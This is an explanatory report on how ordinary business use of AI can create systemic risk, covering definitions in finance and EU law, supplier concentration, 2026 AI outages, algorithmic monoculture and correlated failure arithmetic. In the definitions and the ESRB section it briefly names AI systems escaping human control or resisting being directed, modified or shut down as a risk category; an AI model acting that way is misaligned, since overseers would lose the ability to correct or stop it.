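# How ordinary commercial use of AI contributes to systemic risk

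## What does it mean for ordinary business use of AI to create systemic risk?

Firms use artificial intelligence (AI) to decide who gets a loan, set prices, answer customers and write software. They do so to save money or earn more, usually within the law. Economists, financial regulators and AI researchers have asked whether such ordinary use can do serious damage once enough firms adopt it, because choices that make sense for each firm can together weaken a market, a payment network or a power grid. Economists call this kind of danger systemic risk. Much of the public debate about AI concerns other dangers, such as criminals who use AI to do harm or future systems that escape their developers' control.

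Suppose a lender buys an AI model to score loan applications. The model works well overall, but it underestimates how often self-employed borrowers default, because it was trained on records from years when work was plentiful. The lender therefore makes too many loans to the self-employed and charges them too little interest. When work becomes scarce, the lender and its shareholders lose money, and a manager may lose her job. Other lenders judged those borrowers differently and can keep lending, so a self-employed plumber with sound finances can still get a loan from one of them.

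Suppose that most lenders use this model, or buy from different vendors who all built on one foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model on which many products are built). They all make the same mistake in the same years. For a while nobody notices, because easy credit helps weak borrowers keep up their payments. Then the lenders all take losses and tighten their lending standards at the same time, and the plumber can't find anyone nearby willing to lend.

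Whether an error in a shared model leads to a crisis also depends on how much lenders have lent to the borrowers it misjudges and how much capital they hold. If the model misjudges the self-employed, the unexpected loss, as a share of all loans, is the share of loans made to them, times the error in the predicted default rate, times the share of each bad loan that the lender never recovers. Suppose the self-employed hold 10% of loans, the model predicts a 2% default rate for them when the true rate is 12%, and lenders recover half of each bad loan. The loss is 0.10 × 0.10 × 0.5, or 0.5% of all loans. A lender with capital equal to 10% of its loans loses a twentieth of that capital, which makes for a bad year but not a crisis, even if every lender has the same loss. If the self-employed instead hold 40% of loans and capital is only 4% of loans, the same error loses the lender 2% of its loans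 and half its capital. If only one lender were in that position, the problem would be its own, but if all of them were, sound businesses might lose their credit.

### Systemic, catastrophic and existential risk

The standard definition of systemic risk dates from the financial crisis that began in 2007. The G20 governments wanted a way to tell which institutions and markets could endanger the rest. In response, staff at three international bodies, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), wrote *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009). It defines systemic risk as the risk of a disruption to financial services that is caused by an impairment of all or part of the financial system and could have serious negative consequences for the real economy, meaning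 production, jobs and spending outside finance. A sharp rise in the cost of a service counts as a disruption, even if the service is still available.

This definition rests on the idea of an externality, a cost that a decision imposes on people who have no part in it. Each bank has reason to weigh its own risk against its own return, but much less reason to weigh what its failure would do to everyone else. The plumber's lost credit is an externality. The 2009 guidance also covers the case of the shared model rather well, although it was not written with AI in mind. It says that small institutions can matter collectively if they "fall into distress at the same time".

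Harm can be large without being systemic. A fall in share prices can wipe out savings, depress spending and hurt the whole economy, yet the IMF, BIS and FSB would not call it a systemic event unless it interrupted some financial service, for instance because weakened banks cut their lending. If an AI bookkeeping program makes an error that costs ten million firms €100 each, the total loss is €1 billion, but the error is not systemic if business continues as usual. A two-day failure of card payments might cost less and still be systemic because it interrupts a financial service. The boundary is not sharp, and it depends on economic conditions. In a weak economy, the failure of something fairly minor can set off a general loss of confidence, so the same AI fault might pass unnoticed one year and do great damage in another.

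*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) extends this reasoning from banks to what it calls socio-technical systems, such as power grids, in which people and technology together produce a particular result. The paper is about AI agents, which take actions such as buying, pricing or changing software, as well as producing text. It counts a risk as systemic if the risk could significantly impair such a system or a large part of it, or seriously damage social values, assets or goods. That last clause is loose and would include almost any large harm. A narrower definition, closer to the financial one, is the risk that a failure spreads through enough of a system, or strikes enough of it at once, to stop the system from performing its function.

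Different systems stop working for different reasons. Darius and colleagues point out that a computer virus that hits the devices in a power network can cause a near-instant blackout, while a similar attack on a gas network leaves gas in the pipes. They also allow for slow damage, such as growing polarisation on social media. Their main cases of AI agents going wrong together, in a smart electricity grid and in social welfare, are scenarios they constructed, so they show how such a failure could happen but not how often it would.

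"Systemic" describes how a failure happens, whereas "catastrophic" and "existential" describe how bad the result is. Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on the scale of mass death or a lasting loss of human control over society. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of damage from which humanity never regains its prospects. The financial crisis of 2007–09 was systemic but not catastrophic. A pandemic that killed hundreds of millions of people would be catastrophic but not existential if humanity recovered. A permanent loss of control to AI systems could be all three. Somebody who shows that commercial AI could cause a banking crisis would therefore need a further argument to show that it could cause extinction.

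### Five sources of systemic risk, and what AI adds to them

*Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025) examines how AI might set off or worsen such a failure in finance. It is a December 2025 report for the scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU body that watches over the financial system as a whole. The report begins with weaknesses that finance had long before AI and sorts them into five sources.

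Liquidity mismatch means owing money on demand while holding assets that take time to sell, as when a bank funds thirty-year mortgages with deposits that customers can withdraw at any time. Depositors normally have no reason to check the bank's health. When news makes them check, they rush to withdraw their money, and the run spreads to other banks. Common exposure means that many institutions depend on the same thing, so one wave of mortgage defaults hits every mortgage lender, even those that have never dealt with one another. Interconnectedness means that institutions do deal with one another, so when bank A fails to pay bank B, bank B cannot pay bank C.

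Lack of substitutes means a critical service has very few suppliers. The report's example is the faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike in July 2024 (the report misdates it to 2025), which crashed millions of Windows devices. People had to repair each one by hand. Finally, leverage is heavy use of borrowed money. A lender with €4 of its own behind every €100 of loans has to sell assets or stop lending after a fairly small loss, and its sales lower the prices of assets that other lenders hold.

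Cecchetti and colleagues then list eleven existing features of AI that can make these weaknesses worse.

| Feature of AI | How it can worsen systemic risk |
|---|---|
| Monitoring challenges | Neither users nor supervisors can fully follow a complex system, so exposures build up unseen |
| Concentration and entry barriers | A few suppliers become hubs that customers cannot quickly replace |
| Model uniformity | Similar models give firms similar exposures and similar reactions to news |
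| Overreliance and excessive trust | Good results in calm years tempt people to hand over tasks on which nobody has tested the system |
| Speed | Faster reactions deepen market swings and leave less time to halt them |
| Opacity and concealment | People can hide what they are doing, and trouble comes to light late |
| Malicious uses | Criminals or hostile states get better tools for fraud, market manipulation and cyber-attacks |
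| Hallucinations and misinformation | Many users act on false output, then reverse course together when they find out |
| Reliance on past data | Poor estimates of rare events encourage excessive risk-taking |
| Untested legal status | A court ruling could disable a supplier on which many firms depend |
| Inscrutability | A surprise in a model's behaviour can start a rush out of positions that rested on its output |

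They add two features that AI might one day have: it could escape human control, and people could rely on it so completely that they can no longer do the work themselves.

Several rows of the table apply to the lenders at once. Their shared model is a case of uniformity, and it produces the common exposure. Its training records contain no bad years for the self-employed, which is the problem with past data. Each good year gives the lenders more reason to trust the model and to let it decide larger loans with less checking. A supervisor who inspects the lenders one by one may find each loan book sensible and miss the error they all share. If investors then learn of the flaw, they may pull their money from every lender known to use the model before most of the defaults have happened, and the liquidity mismatch would add to the damage.

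The report also records which of the five sources each feature worsens. Its four economists judge, without measurements, that monitoring challenges worsen all five, and that concentration and model uniformity worsen four each. They record only whether a link exists, and warn that a feature with two links could be more dangerous than one with four. They call the list of features speculative and incomplete. In a shorter policy note based on the report, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues narrow the list to five features: concentration, uniformity, monitoring challenges, overreliance and speed.

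Some of the listed risks are also not new, as the list's compilers acknowledge. Risk managers have long learned the same theory from the same textbooks and bought software from the same few vendors. Algorithmic trading has already caused flash crashes, in which prices plunge within a very short time, but prices soon recovered and few institutions suffered. The concern is that AI could make familiar weaknesses larger and faster-acting, though nobody yet knows by how much. Cecchetti and colleagues argue that the risks come from how firms and societies choose to deploy AI, not from the technology itself, which is partly why their remedies are mostly adjustments to existing financial rules. Apart from malicious uses and deliberate concealment, everything in the table can happen while each firm acts in good faith.

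### The different meaning in EU law

The EU's AI Act of 2024 defines systemic risk differently. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, it is a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", the law's near-equivalent of foundation models. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced such models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so widely or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model's developer to the firms that build on the model and their customers.

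A voluntary code of practice sets out how developers can comply. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the relevant part, names four specified systemic risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, where humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyber-attacks
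- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions

Developers must always assess these four risks and look for others, according to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The four are mostly ways that a catastrophe, in the sense given above, could happen, and three of them largely concern what a hostile person could do with a powerful model. California's Senate Bill 53 covers similar risks but attaches duties to "catastrophic risk", a term with no direct counterpart in the EU regime, according to work cited in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026).

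The lenders' shared model largely falls outside this definition. It may be far from the most advanced software, and the danger comes from how many firms use it. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) contrasts systemic risk with the AI Act's separate "high-risk" category, which covers particular uses such as employment, education and access to essential services. Scoring loan applicants falls under the last of these. But the resulting duties apply to each system separately, so a system can pass every check and still become dangerous because forty lenders have bought it. Much other business software, such as a shop's pricing tool, falls into a residual category. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the law only encourages voluntary codes of conduct for this category.

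The code of practice partly closes this gap. Its wider examples of risks for developers to consider include those to economic security and critical infrastructure, and it treats a model's number of business users, and its tendency to collude or clash with other AI systems, as possible sources of systemic risk. But a risk still counts only if it is specific to the most advanced capabilities. The chairs who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, and they asked the Commission to keep it that way. That is a defensible aim for a law about the most powerful models, but it means that the AI Act's use of the label "systemic risk" is little indication of whether anyone is watching for the kind that worries central banks. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) also criticises the tie to "the most advanced" models, arguing that risks are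 moving from models to the systems and agents built on them faster than the definition can keep up. Cecchetti and colleagues object that current rules, including the AI Act, concentrate on protecting individuals and shielding firms from liability, and may not do enough about risks to the system.

### Ordinary use, misuse, accident and coordination failure

Ordinary commercial use is a firm's lawful use of AI to earn or save money, with no intent to harm. Misuse is the use of AI by someone who intends harm, such as a criminal or a hostile state. (The AI Act again differs, because its "reasonably foreseeable misuse" includes innocent use of a system for something other than its intended purpose.) An accident is unintended harm caused by a fault or unexpected behaviour in a system. A coordination failure among AI systems occurs when several systems, each serving its own user, together produce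 an outcome that all the users would have preferred to avoid. For example, several funds' trading agents might all sell to protect their own clients and together cause a crash that ruins those clients.

One event can belong to more than one of these classes, because "ordinary commercial use" describes the setting and the other three describe what goes wrong in it. The lenders' losses are an accident in the course of ordinary commercial use. Suppose instead that a fraudster discovers the model's blind spot and floods all the lenders with applications written to exploit it. Misuse would then cause the losses, but the same fraud would work on every lender only because they had all lawfully bought the same model to save money.

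## How dependent are firms on a few AI suppliers, and what happens if one fails?

Lenders that all bought the same scoring model could in principle drop it the day they learned it was flawed. In practice, that depends on how much of their work the model had taken over and whether anyone else, inside or outside the firm, could do that work instead. These two factors matter just as much when the model is sound but the supplier's service stops.

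### How a firm comes to rely on AI

Before one of those lenders has bought any AI product, a loan officer starts pasting business plans into a chatbot and asking for summaries. AI is optional at this point. It saves her twenty minutes a plan and costs almost nothing, and if the chatbot is down she reads the plan herself. Her managers may not know that she uses it. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) describes a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 alumni of the bank's small-business programme, in which about 74% of the owners who used AI had no formal policy on how their employees may use it.

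The time AI saves individuals often doesn't translate into profit for their organisations. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,719 people at organisations of all sizes for *The state of AI in 2026*, a report by the consultancy McKinsey. About 80% said that AI had made them more productive, but only 37% attributed any of their organisation's operating profit to it, about the same share as a year earlier. The few organisations with large gains tended to have rebuilt their workflows around AI instead of adding it to the old ones. The survey can't show that the rebuilding caused the gains, but it gives managers a reason to try the same approach.

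So the lender makes the summary a standard step, puts it straight into the loan file, and gives each officer more applications. Removing the summary later would mean rewriting procedures and deadlines. Changing supplier would mean rewriting and retesting the instructions, because another model responds to them differently. Firms that try to avoid one vendor can also become dependent on another. In the McKinsey survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product because AI coding tools let it build the same thing in-house. Such a firm may later need a coding tool to maintain software that none of its staff wrote.

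Next the lender lets the model approve loans below €20,000 by itself. The lender now saves on salaries, and customers get their answer at once. But the staff who used to decide these loans leave or lose practice. *FIFAI II*, from Canada's banking supervisor, OSFI, summarises an October 2025 workshop of Canadian authorities and financial firms, where participants warned that over-reliance on AI could cause employees to lose skills. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, found that financial firms, especially traditional ones, worry more than their regulators do about losing human oversight and about "collective forgetting" (60% against 42%).

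Eventually the lender cannot run without the model. Suppose ten officers used to judge ten applications each per day, and four officers together now handle 400 a day with the model's help. The lender cut its prices to win that volume, and its rivals did the same. If the model stops, the four officers can judge only 40 applications a day by hand, a tenth of what comes in, even if they have lost none of their skill. Keeping the other six officers would raise that only to a quarter, and the lender would be paying salaries that its rivals don't.

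Even a supplier that never fails can exploit this dependence by raising its price. *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) models an economy that buys AI from a single foreign supplier, which charges a fee for each use and a fixed fee for access. The supplier typically sets the usage fee as high as it can without driving firms back to human workers, and if a government caps one fee, the supplier recovers the money through the other. Real AI developers compete with one another, so this is a limiting case. Still, a lender that has dismissed its loan officers will accept a higher price than one that could quickly rehire them.

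### How far adoption has gone

The main surveys measure AI use and provide much less information about dependence. The US Census Bureau surveys about 200,000 businesses every two weeks, asking whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. Until November 2025 the question covered AI used "in producing goods or services", and it now covers "any of its business functions". A Federal Reserve note (2026) implies that the old question gave a figure of about 9% in mid-2025. The new question gave 17% that November, so much of the increase is probably due to the change in wording.

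The share has grown since then under the same definition. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts it between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026. It reached 24.6% in the two weeks to 4 October 2026, according to Census results compiled in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The Bureau then changed the question again because of an executive order, and now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)" (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The new name seems to have made little difference so far, as the figure for the two weeks to 1 November was 25.0%.

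The quarter of firms that use AI account for more than a quarter of the economy, because large firms use it more. By Willison's calculation, about 41% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI in the six surveys up to early October. But these figures count a firm that drafted one advertisement with a chatbot the same as a bank that automated its lending. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail, using extra questions that the Census Bureau asked between November 2025 and February 2026. Of the firms that used AI, 57% used it in only one to three business functions. Sales and marketing was the most common, at 52%, while production, distribution and sourcing were the least common. Two-thirds used AI only to help people with their tasks and not to replace any. The paper's abstract puts AI use at 18% of firms, or 32% when weighted by employment.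 Only about one business in ten answered the extra questions, so none of these numbers is precise. They suggest that the typical American firm using AI in early 2026 was much closer to one that treats it as an optional aid than to a lender that can't do without it.

Other counts are much higher because they measure something else. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, 2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product or service in September 2026, but a subscription doesn't show that any work depends on it. Goldman Sachs found that 86% of its programme's alumni used AI, but only 18% of those users had fully integrated it into their core operations. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked small firms about something closer to dependence. Of those that used AI, 78% said that limits on access would slow their growth and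 75% said that such limits would hurt their profits, according to Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (2026). But a firm can lose some profit and stay open, and the Chamber has an interest in showing that limits would hurt.

McKinsey's survey covers AI agents, defined as systems built on foundation models that can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow on their own. Among respondents at organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion, 40% said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one function, up from 27% a year before. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. Across all respondents, no more than about 12% reported scaling agents in any given function. Scaling was most common in IT, knowledge management and software engineering. These figures are based on the answers of individual employees rather than a census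 of large firms.

Adoption looks further advanced in finance, where a failure could most easily become systemic. The Cambridge survey covered 628 organisations between October 2025 and January 2026: 352 financial firms, 146 AI vendors, and 130 central banks and other regulators. Of the financial firms, 81% were adopting AI at some level and 40% had moved beyond pilots, but only 14% considered it transformational for their strategy. Most of the leading uses were in the back office, though some were closer to critical work. 57% of firms were at least piloting AI for fraud detection and 54% for modelling credit risk, but a bank can keep operating if a pilot fails. Participation was voluntary, so the survey probably attracted firms already keen on AI. The sample also leans towards smaller institutions, which makes it a poor guide to the banks whose failure would matter most.

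Supervisors would most want to know what a firm would have to stop doing if it lost its AI for a day, but none of these surveys included that question.

### A few suppliers at each layer

An AI product depends on several other products. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements, writing in the Cambridge report, divide the supply chain into five layers: chips and other hardware, cloud computing, training data, foundation models, and the applications people use. High fixed costs favour large producers at many of these layers, and the economists note that some companies are active in all five.

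Concentration is most extreme in chips. Athey and Scott Morton point to Nvidia's dominance in the advanced chips that AI needs, and the company's estimated share of the market for data-centre graphics processors was roughly 90% in 2023. The UK's competition authority found in 2025 that Amazon and Microsoft each received 30–40% of British customers' spending on basic cloud infrastructure, with Google a distant third.

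The Cambridge survey gives a rough picture of foundation model use in the financial industry. Five providers accounted for over 80% of the models that its respondents used. The table shows the share of financial firms that used each main supplier. Firms could name several, so these are not market shares.

| Supplier | Fintechs | Traditional institutions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (models) | 85% | 64% |
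| Google (models) | 64% | 47% |
| Anthropic (models) | 42% | 24% |
| No foundation model | 2% | 9% |
| Amazon (cloud) | 57% | 29% |
| Microsoft (cloud) | 19% | 43% |
| Google (cloud) | 28% | 19% |
| No cloud provider | 11% | 17% |

Fintechs (technology-based financial firms, often young) tend to use Amazon's cloud, while traditional institutions tend to use Microsoft's, so losing either would hurt one part of the industry more than the other. The two groups differ less in their choice of models, with OpenAI leading in both. The survey's totals imply that the average firm uses between two and three model providers. Having several providers protects a firm from the failure of one only if it can move the same task to another. Many firms may use one model for code and another for customer service, with neither ready to replace the other.

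Athey and Scott Morton observe that applications as varied as writing assistants, language tutors and customer service platforms all depend on a few foundation models. Two rival banks may buy chatbots from different vendors without knowing that both vendors send customers' questions to the same model. Even if the vendors use different models, the models' developers may rent computers from the same cloud company. Participants in OSFI's workshop called these "nth party" dependencies, meaning dependencies on suppliers further up the chain, with whom the bank has no contract.

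Such a hidden link can make a backup much less effective. Suppose that a firm has two model providers and each is unavailable for 0.5% of the year, about 44 hours. If they fail independently, both are down together for 0.5% of 0.5% of the year, or 13 minutes. Now suppose that both run in one cloud data centre, which the firm may not know about, and that the data centre fails for 0.1% of the year. Both providers are then down together for nearly nine hours a year, almost entirely because of the data centre.

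How quickly a failure disrupts firms depends on which layer of the supply chain it hits. If a cloud service or a model fails, work that relies on it stops within minutes. If a chip factory shuts down, the chips already in data centres keep working, but over the following months it becomes harder to add capacity and replace broken parts. Concentration may be most extreme in chips, but it is a less urgent worry for a bank that needs to process payments today.

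### What happened when suppliers failed

The two best-known supplier failures were not failures of AI. In one, on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to its security software, a small file listing suspicious behaviour to look for. The file required 21 pieces of data, but the software supplied only 20. The software crashed when it tried to read the missing one, and because it runs in the core of Windows, the whole machine crashed too. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then, Microsoft estimated, about 8.5 million devices had crashed. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but they included machines at airlines, hospitals and banks. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Parametrix, an insurance analytics firm, estimated that the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, had direct losses of $5.4 billion.

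Amazon's cloud broke down on 20 October 2025. According to the company, two automatic processes that update the internet address of a database service in Northern Virginia interfered with each other and left the address blank. Other Amazon services depend on that database, so they failed too. Engineers restored the address within three hours, but the system that starts new servers had fallen so far behind that normal service took about fifteen hours to return. The fault hit payment apps, games and at least one large British bank. Downdetector, a website that collects outage complaints, received about 17 million worldwide. CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers, estimated insured losses at between $38 million and $581 million.

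Both cases are analogies for AI, and neither involved a bad judgement by a model. In each, a small mistake at a supplier reached thousands of customers before any of them could react, and the same could happen with an AI supplier. An attacker who disabled the same supplier would affect as many customers just as quickly.

In 2026 AI providers had outages of their own. *Claude.ai unavailable and elevated errors on the API* (2026) records one on 28 April at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. For 78 minutes users had trouble reaching the Claude website or logging in to its coding tool, and requests failed on the interface through which other companies' software uses the models. CrowdStrike's faulty file was in circulation for the same length of time. Claude's customers could resume work once service returned, whereas the machines that CrowdStrike's file had crashed stayed down after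 the file was withdrawn until somebody repaired them, which took days for some customers.

An AI outage can leave problems behind if agents are working when it happens. During an outage in August 2026, developers who had built Claude into live products reported failed requests, according to Outlook Business' *Claude users reported problems across Chat, Code, the app and API*. One user warned that people who had left agents running overnight would "find their work undone in the morning". This is a single complaint on a website, but a person using an AI tool does notice an outage at once, while an agent working alone may fail without anyone noticing until later.

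On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and xAI's Grok all had trouble at the same time. RTTNews' *ChatGPT, Claude And Grok Hit Outages At The Same Time* (2026) reports that complaints about ChatGPT on Downdetector peaked at over 74,000, and that Microsoft's cloud was also having problems, which led people to suspect a common cause. The Greek news site insider.gr's *Έπεσαν ChatGTP, Grok, Claude και Gemini* also suggests a fault in shared cloud or internet infrastructure, but neither article gives proof. The company statements quoted in Republic World's *Global AI Blackout* don't settle the matter. Anthropic said that it had identified the cause of its errors, but did not mention any supplier shared with the others. Another possible explanation is that users locked out of one chatbot rushed to the rest and overloaded them. If so, the providers would be linked even without a common supplier, and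 each would be least reliable as a backup when customers needed one.

insider.gr reports that Cursor, a popular program for writing code with AI, stopped working almost immediately that day because it relies on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Both providers had problems at the same time.

Smaller failures continued through the autumn. On 23 November Claude had errors for another 78 minutes, according to *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026) by IsAIDownNow, a tracker that quotes the provider's status page. The errors affected five named models and others, so switching from Anthropic's largest model to a smaller one would not have helped customers. Two days later some users of ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool had problems for 4 hours and 24 minutes, according to IsAIDownNow's *ChatGPT problems on 25 November 2026* (2026).

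These were failures of AI suppliers, but still not of AI judgement, because the models stopped answering rather than giving wrong answers. Everybody can see an outage, which makes it easier to deal with than an error that many models share. None of these accounts includes an estimate of what customers lost, and none mentions a bank that could not make payments or a hospital that had to turn patients away. They therefore show nothing systemic by the definition of systemic risk used for finance. The outages were short, and most firms still used AI for work that could wait an hour or two, though the kind of work is changing as firms hand over more decisions.

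### Is one large supplier safer than many small ones?

Large suppliers, however, can afford engineers on duty around the clock, spare data centres and far more testing than a small firm could. In the November outage, Anthropic announced a fix 18 minutes after the errors began. A lender that ran its own models on its own machines might well have more outages and take longer to fix them. CrowdStrike's customers, too, bought its software because they would have been worse at stopping intruders themselves.

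Both sides of the argument can be right. Suppose 100 lenders each have their own small supplier, and each supplier is down 1% of the time, independently of the others. On average, one lender is down at any moment. If all 100 instead share a large supplier that is down 0.1% of the time, the average falls to a tenth of a lender. If harm is proportional to the number of lenders that are down, the large supplier causes a tenth of the harm on average.

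But the harm may grow faster than the number of lenders down. The plumber from the earlier example can go elsewhere if one lender has an outage, but if they all do, he can't get the credit he needs to pay his own suppliers. Suppose that harm rises with the square of the number of lenders down at once. The average of that square is about 2 with independent suppliers and 10 with the shared supplier (100 squared times 0.001). On this assumption, the shared supplier does five times as much expected harm to the economy, even though it is ten times more reliable for each lender.

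The harm from a supplier's failure depends on what the AI is used for. If it writes marketing copy, an outage hurts nobody outside the firm, and the more reliable supplier is the better choice for everyone. For payments, customers need at least one provider to be working at all times, so how many providers fail at once matters more than how often failures happen. A ten-hour failure is also worse than ten one-hour failures if firms can queue their work for one hour but not for ten.

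It is also unclear how reliable the AI providers are. The argument for size rests largely on established cloud companies, which have had about two decades to learn. IsDown's *Claude Outage History* lists 183 outages at Claude within twelve months, or about one every two days. The count includes minor outages, such as one in February 2026 that lasted 21 hours but affected only customers' usage reports. Still, this record falls far short of establishing the 0.1% used in the example.

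Firms may not have a real choice between one large supplier and many small ones. Training an advanced foundation model is so expensive that most small AI vendors build on a large developer's model. A lender that switches to such a vendor is still exposed to the developer's failures, and now to the vendor's as well. To be independent, it would have to run a model on its own computers, such as one that anyone can download, and accept higher costs and probably more frequent breakdowns.

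## What happens when many firms use the same or similar models?

A lender that runs a model on its own computers no longer depends on a supplier's service, but it still depends on the model being right. If other lenders run copies of the same model, they will all make the same mistakes. When many decision-makers use the same or similar models, researchers call it algorithmic monoculture. The term comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a whole region's harvest if the region has planted only one variety of a crop.

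*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that firms can lose from monoculture even in normal years. The comparison with farming suggests a trade-off instead, in which firms get better decisions in normal years and accept a small chance of a shared disaster.

### How a more accurate model can leave every firm worse off

In the paper's example, two firms each want to hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm can have its own recruiters rank the candidates or buy a ranking from a vendor that sells both firms the same list. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest candidate on its list who is still available. Suppose the vendor ranks the candidates A, C, B, while one firm's recruiters put B at the top. If only the other firm buys the vendor's list, the two firms hire A and B. If both buy it, they hire A and C.

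Losing B matters even though the vendor's list is more accurate than the recruiters. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare the situation to a committee that has made one hire from its ranking and now needs a second. The committee can take the next name on the list, or meet again and rank the remaining candidates afresh. Under many standard assumptions about how rankings go wrong, the fresh ranking gives a better second hire on average. If the first ranking undervalued an excellent candidate, reusing it repeats the error, which a new ranking might correct.

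Here is an example of how this can trap both firms. Suppose three candidates would add €20,000, €10,000 and nothing to a firm's yearly profit. Recruiters put the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the vendor's list does so 60% of the time. The average gains for a firm shown below are calculated with the Mallows model, one of the ranking models in the paper, in which a ranking is less likely the further it is from the true order.

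| | Rival uses its recruiters | Rival buys the list |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its recruiters | €12,415 | €12,288 |
| Firm buys the list | €12,766 | €12,358 |

A firm gains by buying the list whatever its rival does, so both buy it, and each ends up €57 worse off on average than if neither had. The firm that hires first gains from the better list (€14,716 instead of €14,286), but the firm that hires second loses more (€10,000 instead of €10,544) because it no longer has an independent assessment of the candidates. Kleinberg and Raghavan liken this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes every driver's journey longer.

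They prove that, however good the recruiters are, some more accurate algorithm will create this trap if two conditions hold. First, a second opinion must be worth having, as in the committee's case. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when the firm before it chose less accurately and so left better candidates behind. But the trap may exist only within a narrow range of accuracy. In the example above, it exists only if the vendor's list puts the best candidate first between about 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. If the list did so 64% of the time, both firms would gain by sharing it.

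The losses that Kleinberg and Raghavan calculate are also small in their simplest cases. With two firms, three candidates and normally distributed errors, one loss is about 4%. With three firms and four candidates, each firm's average result falls from 0.552 to 0.551. Under another standard ranking model, sharing a ranking makes no difference, and under a third, a firm can do better with its rival's ranking than with an equally accurate one of its own. They find very large losses only when they allow some hires to cost a firm more than they bring in, or use a ranking model that ignores how far apart the candidates are.

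Later theoretical work mostly suggests that the problem is milder. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the loss in a similar hiring market and finds no grave risk to overall welfare. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that results improve greatly if firms consider which candidates their rivals will pursue instead of just following the algorithm's ranking. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that the loss is modest when firms can choose whether to adopt the shared model. In its simulations, a shared score that averages all the firms' estimates can match or beat their separate judgements. The usual loss therefore comes from discarding information, which a well-built shared model can avoid.

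These results all concern the average quality of decisions. Systemic risk depends most on whether a shared model is wrong for every firm at once, which can happen even if the model is excellent on average.

### The arithmetic of failing together

Suppose that each of N lenders fails in a given year with probability p. Let r be the correlation between any two lenders' failures, which is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail or survive together. On average a share p of the lenders fails, whatever r is. The variance of that share, which measures how widely it swings from year to year, is

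p(1 − p) [r + (1 − r)/N]

This formula is the variance of the sum of N yes-or-no outcomes, divided by N². Each lender contributes p(1 − p) to the variance of the sum, and each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs of lenders contributes r times p(1 − p). With 1,000 lenders there are 999,000 such pairs, so even a modest correlation makes the pairs contribute more than the individual lenders.

If p is 1% and N is 1,000, an average of ten lenders fail each year. With r = 0, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is about 0.3% of lenders, so a year with twenty failures would be very unusual. With r = 0.3, it is about 5.5%, or 55 lenders. Adding lenders barely reduces it. With a million lenders, the standard deviation is still about 5.4%, because only the second term in the brackets shrinks as N grows. By this measure, 1,000 lenders with a correlation of 0.3 spread risk no better than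 three or four independent ones. For 1,000 lenders, even a correlation of 0.01 more than triples the standard deviation, from about 0.3% to about 1%.

Knowing p and r isn't enough to tell how severe a bad year will be. Suppose that in 30% of years the lenders either all fail or all survive, and in the other years they fail independently. Then r = 0.3, and the entire industry fails about once in 330 years. The same p and r can also describe an industry that has no failures in most years but loses 31% of its lenders about once in 31 years. An economy might survive repeated crises of the second kind but not a single one of the first.

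### Many agents on one foundation model

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) models the harm done by many AI agents built on one foundation model. In the paper's model, the harm an agent does has two parts. One part varies independently from agent to agent. The other comes from a shock to the shared foundation model, such as a faulty update or an attack that works on every copy, and it hits all the agents together. Nagaraj and Lee both work at the Federal Reserve, but they write in their own names and call the paper preliminary.

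In Nagaraj and Lee's main numerical example, each agent's own part of the harm averages 0.15 (the units are arbitrary). The shock has a 3% probability and adds 1 to the average harm per agent, so expected harm per agent is 0.15 + 0.03 × 1, or 0.18. The expected shortfall is the average harm in the worst 5% of cases. With a very large number of agents, their own parts average out to 0.15 in every case, but the shock occurs in three-fifths of the worst cases. The expected shortfall is therefore 0.15 + 0.6 × 1, or 0.75, about four times the expected harm. Without the shock, it would fall to 0.15 as the number of agents grew.

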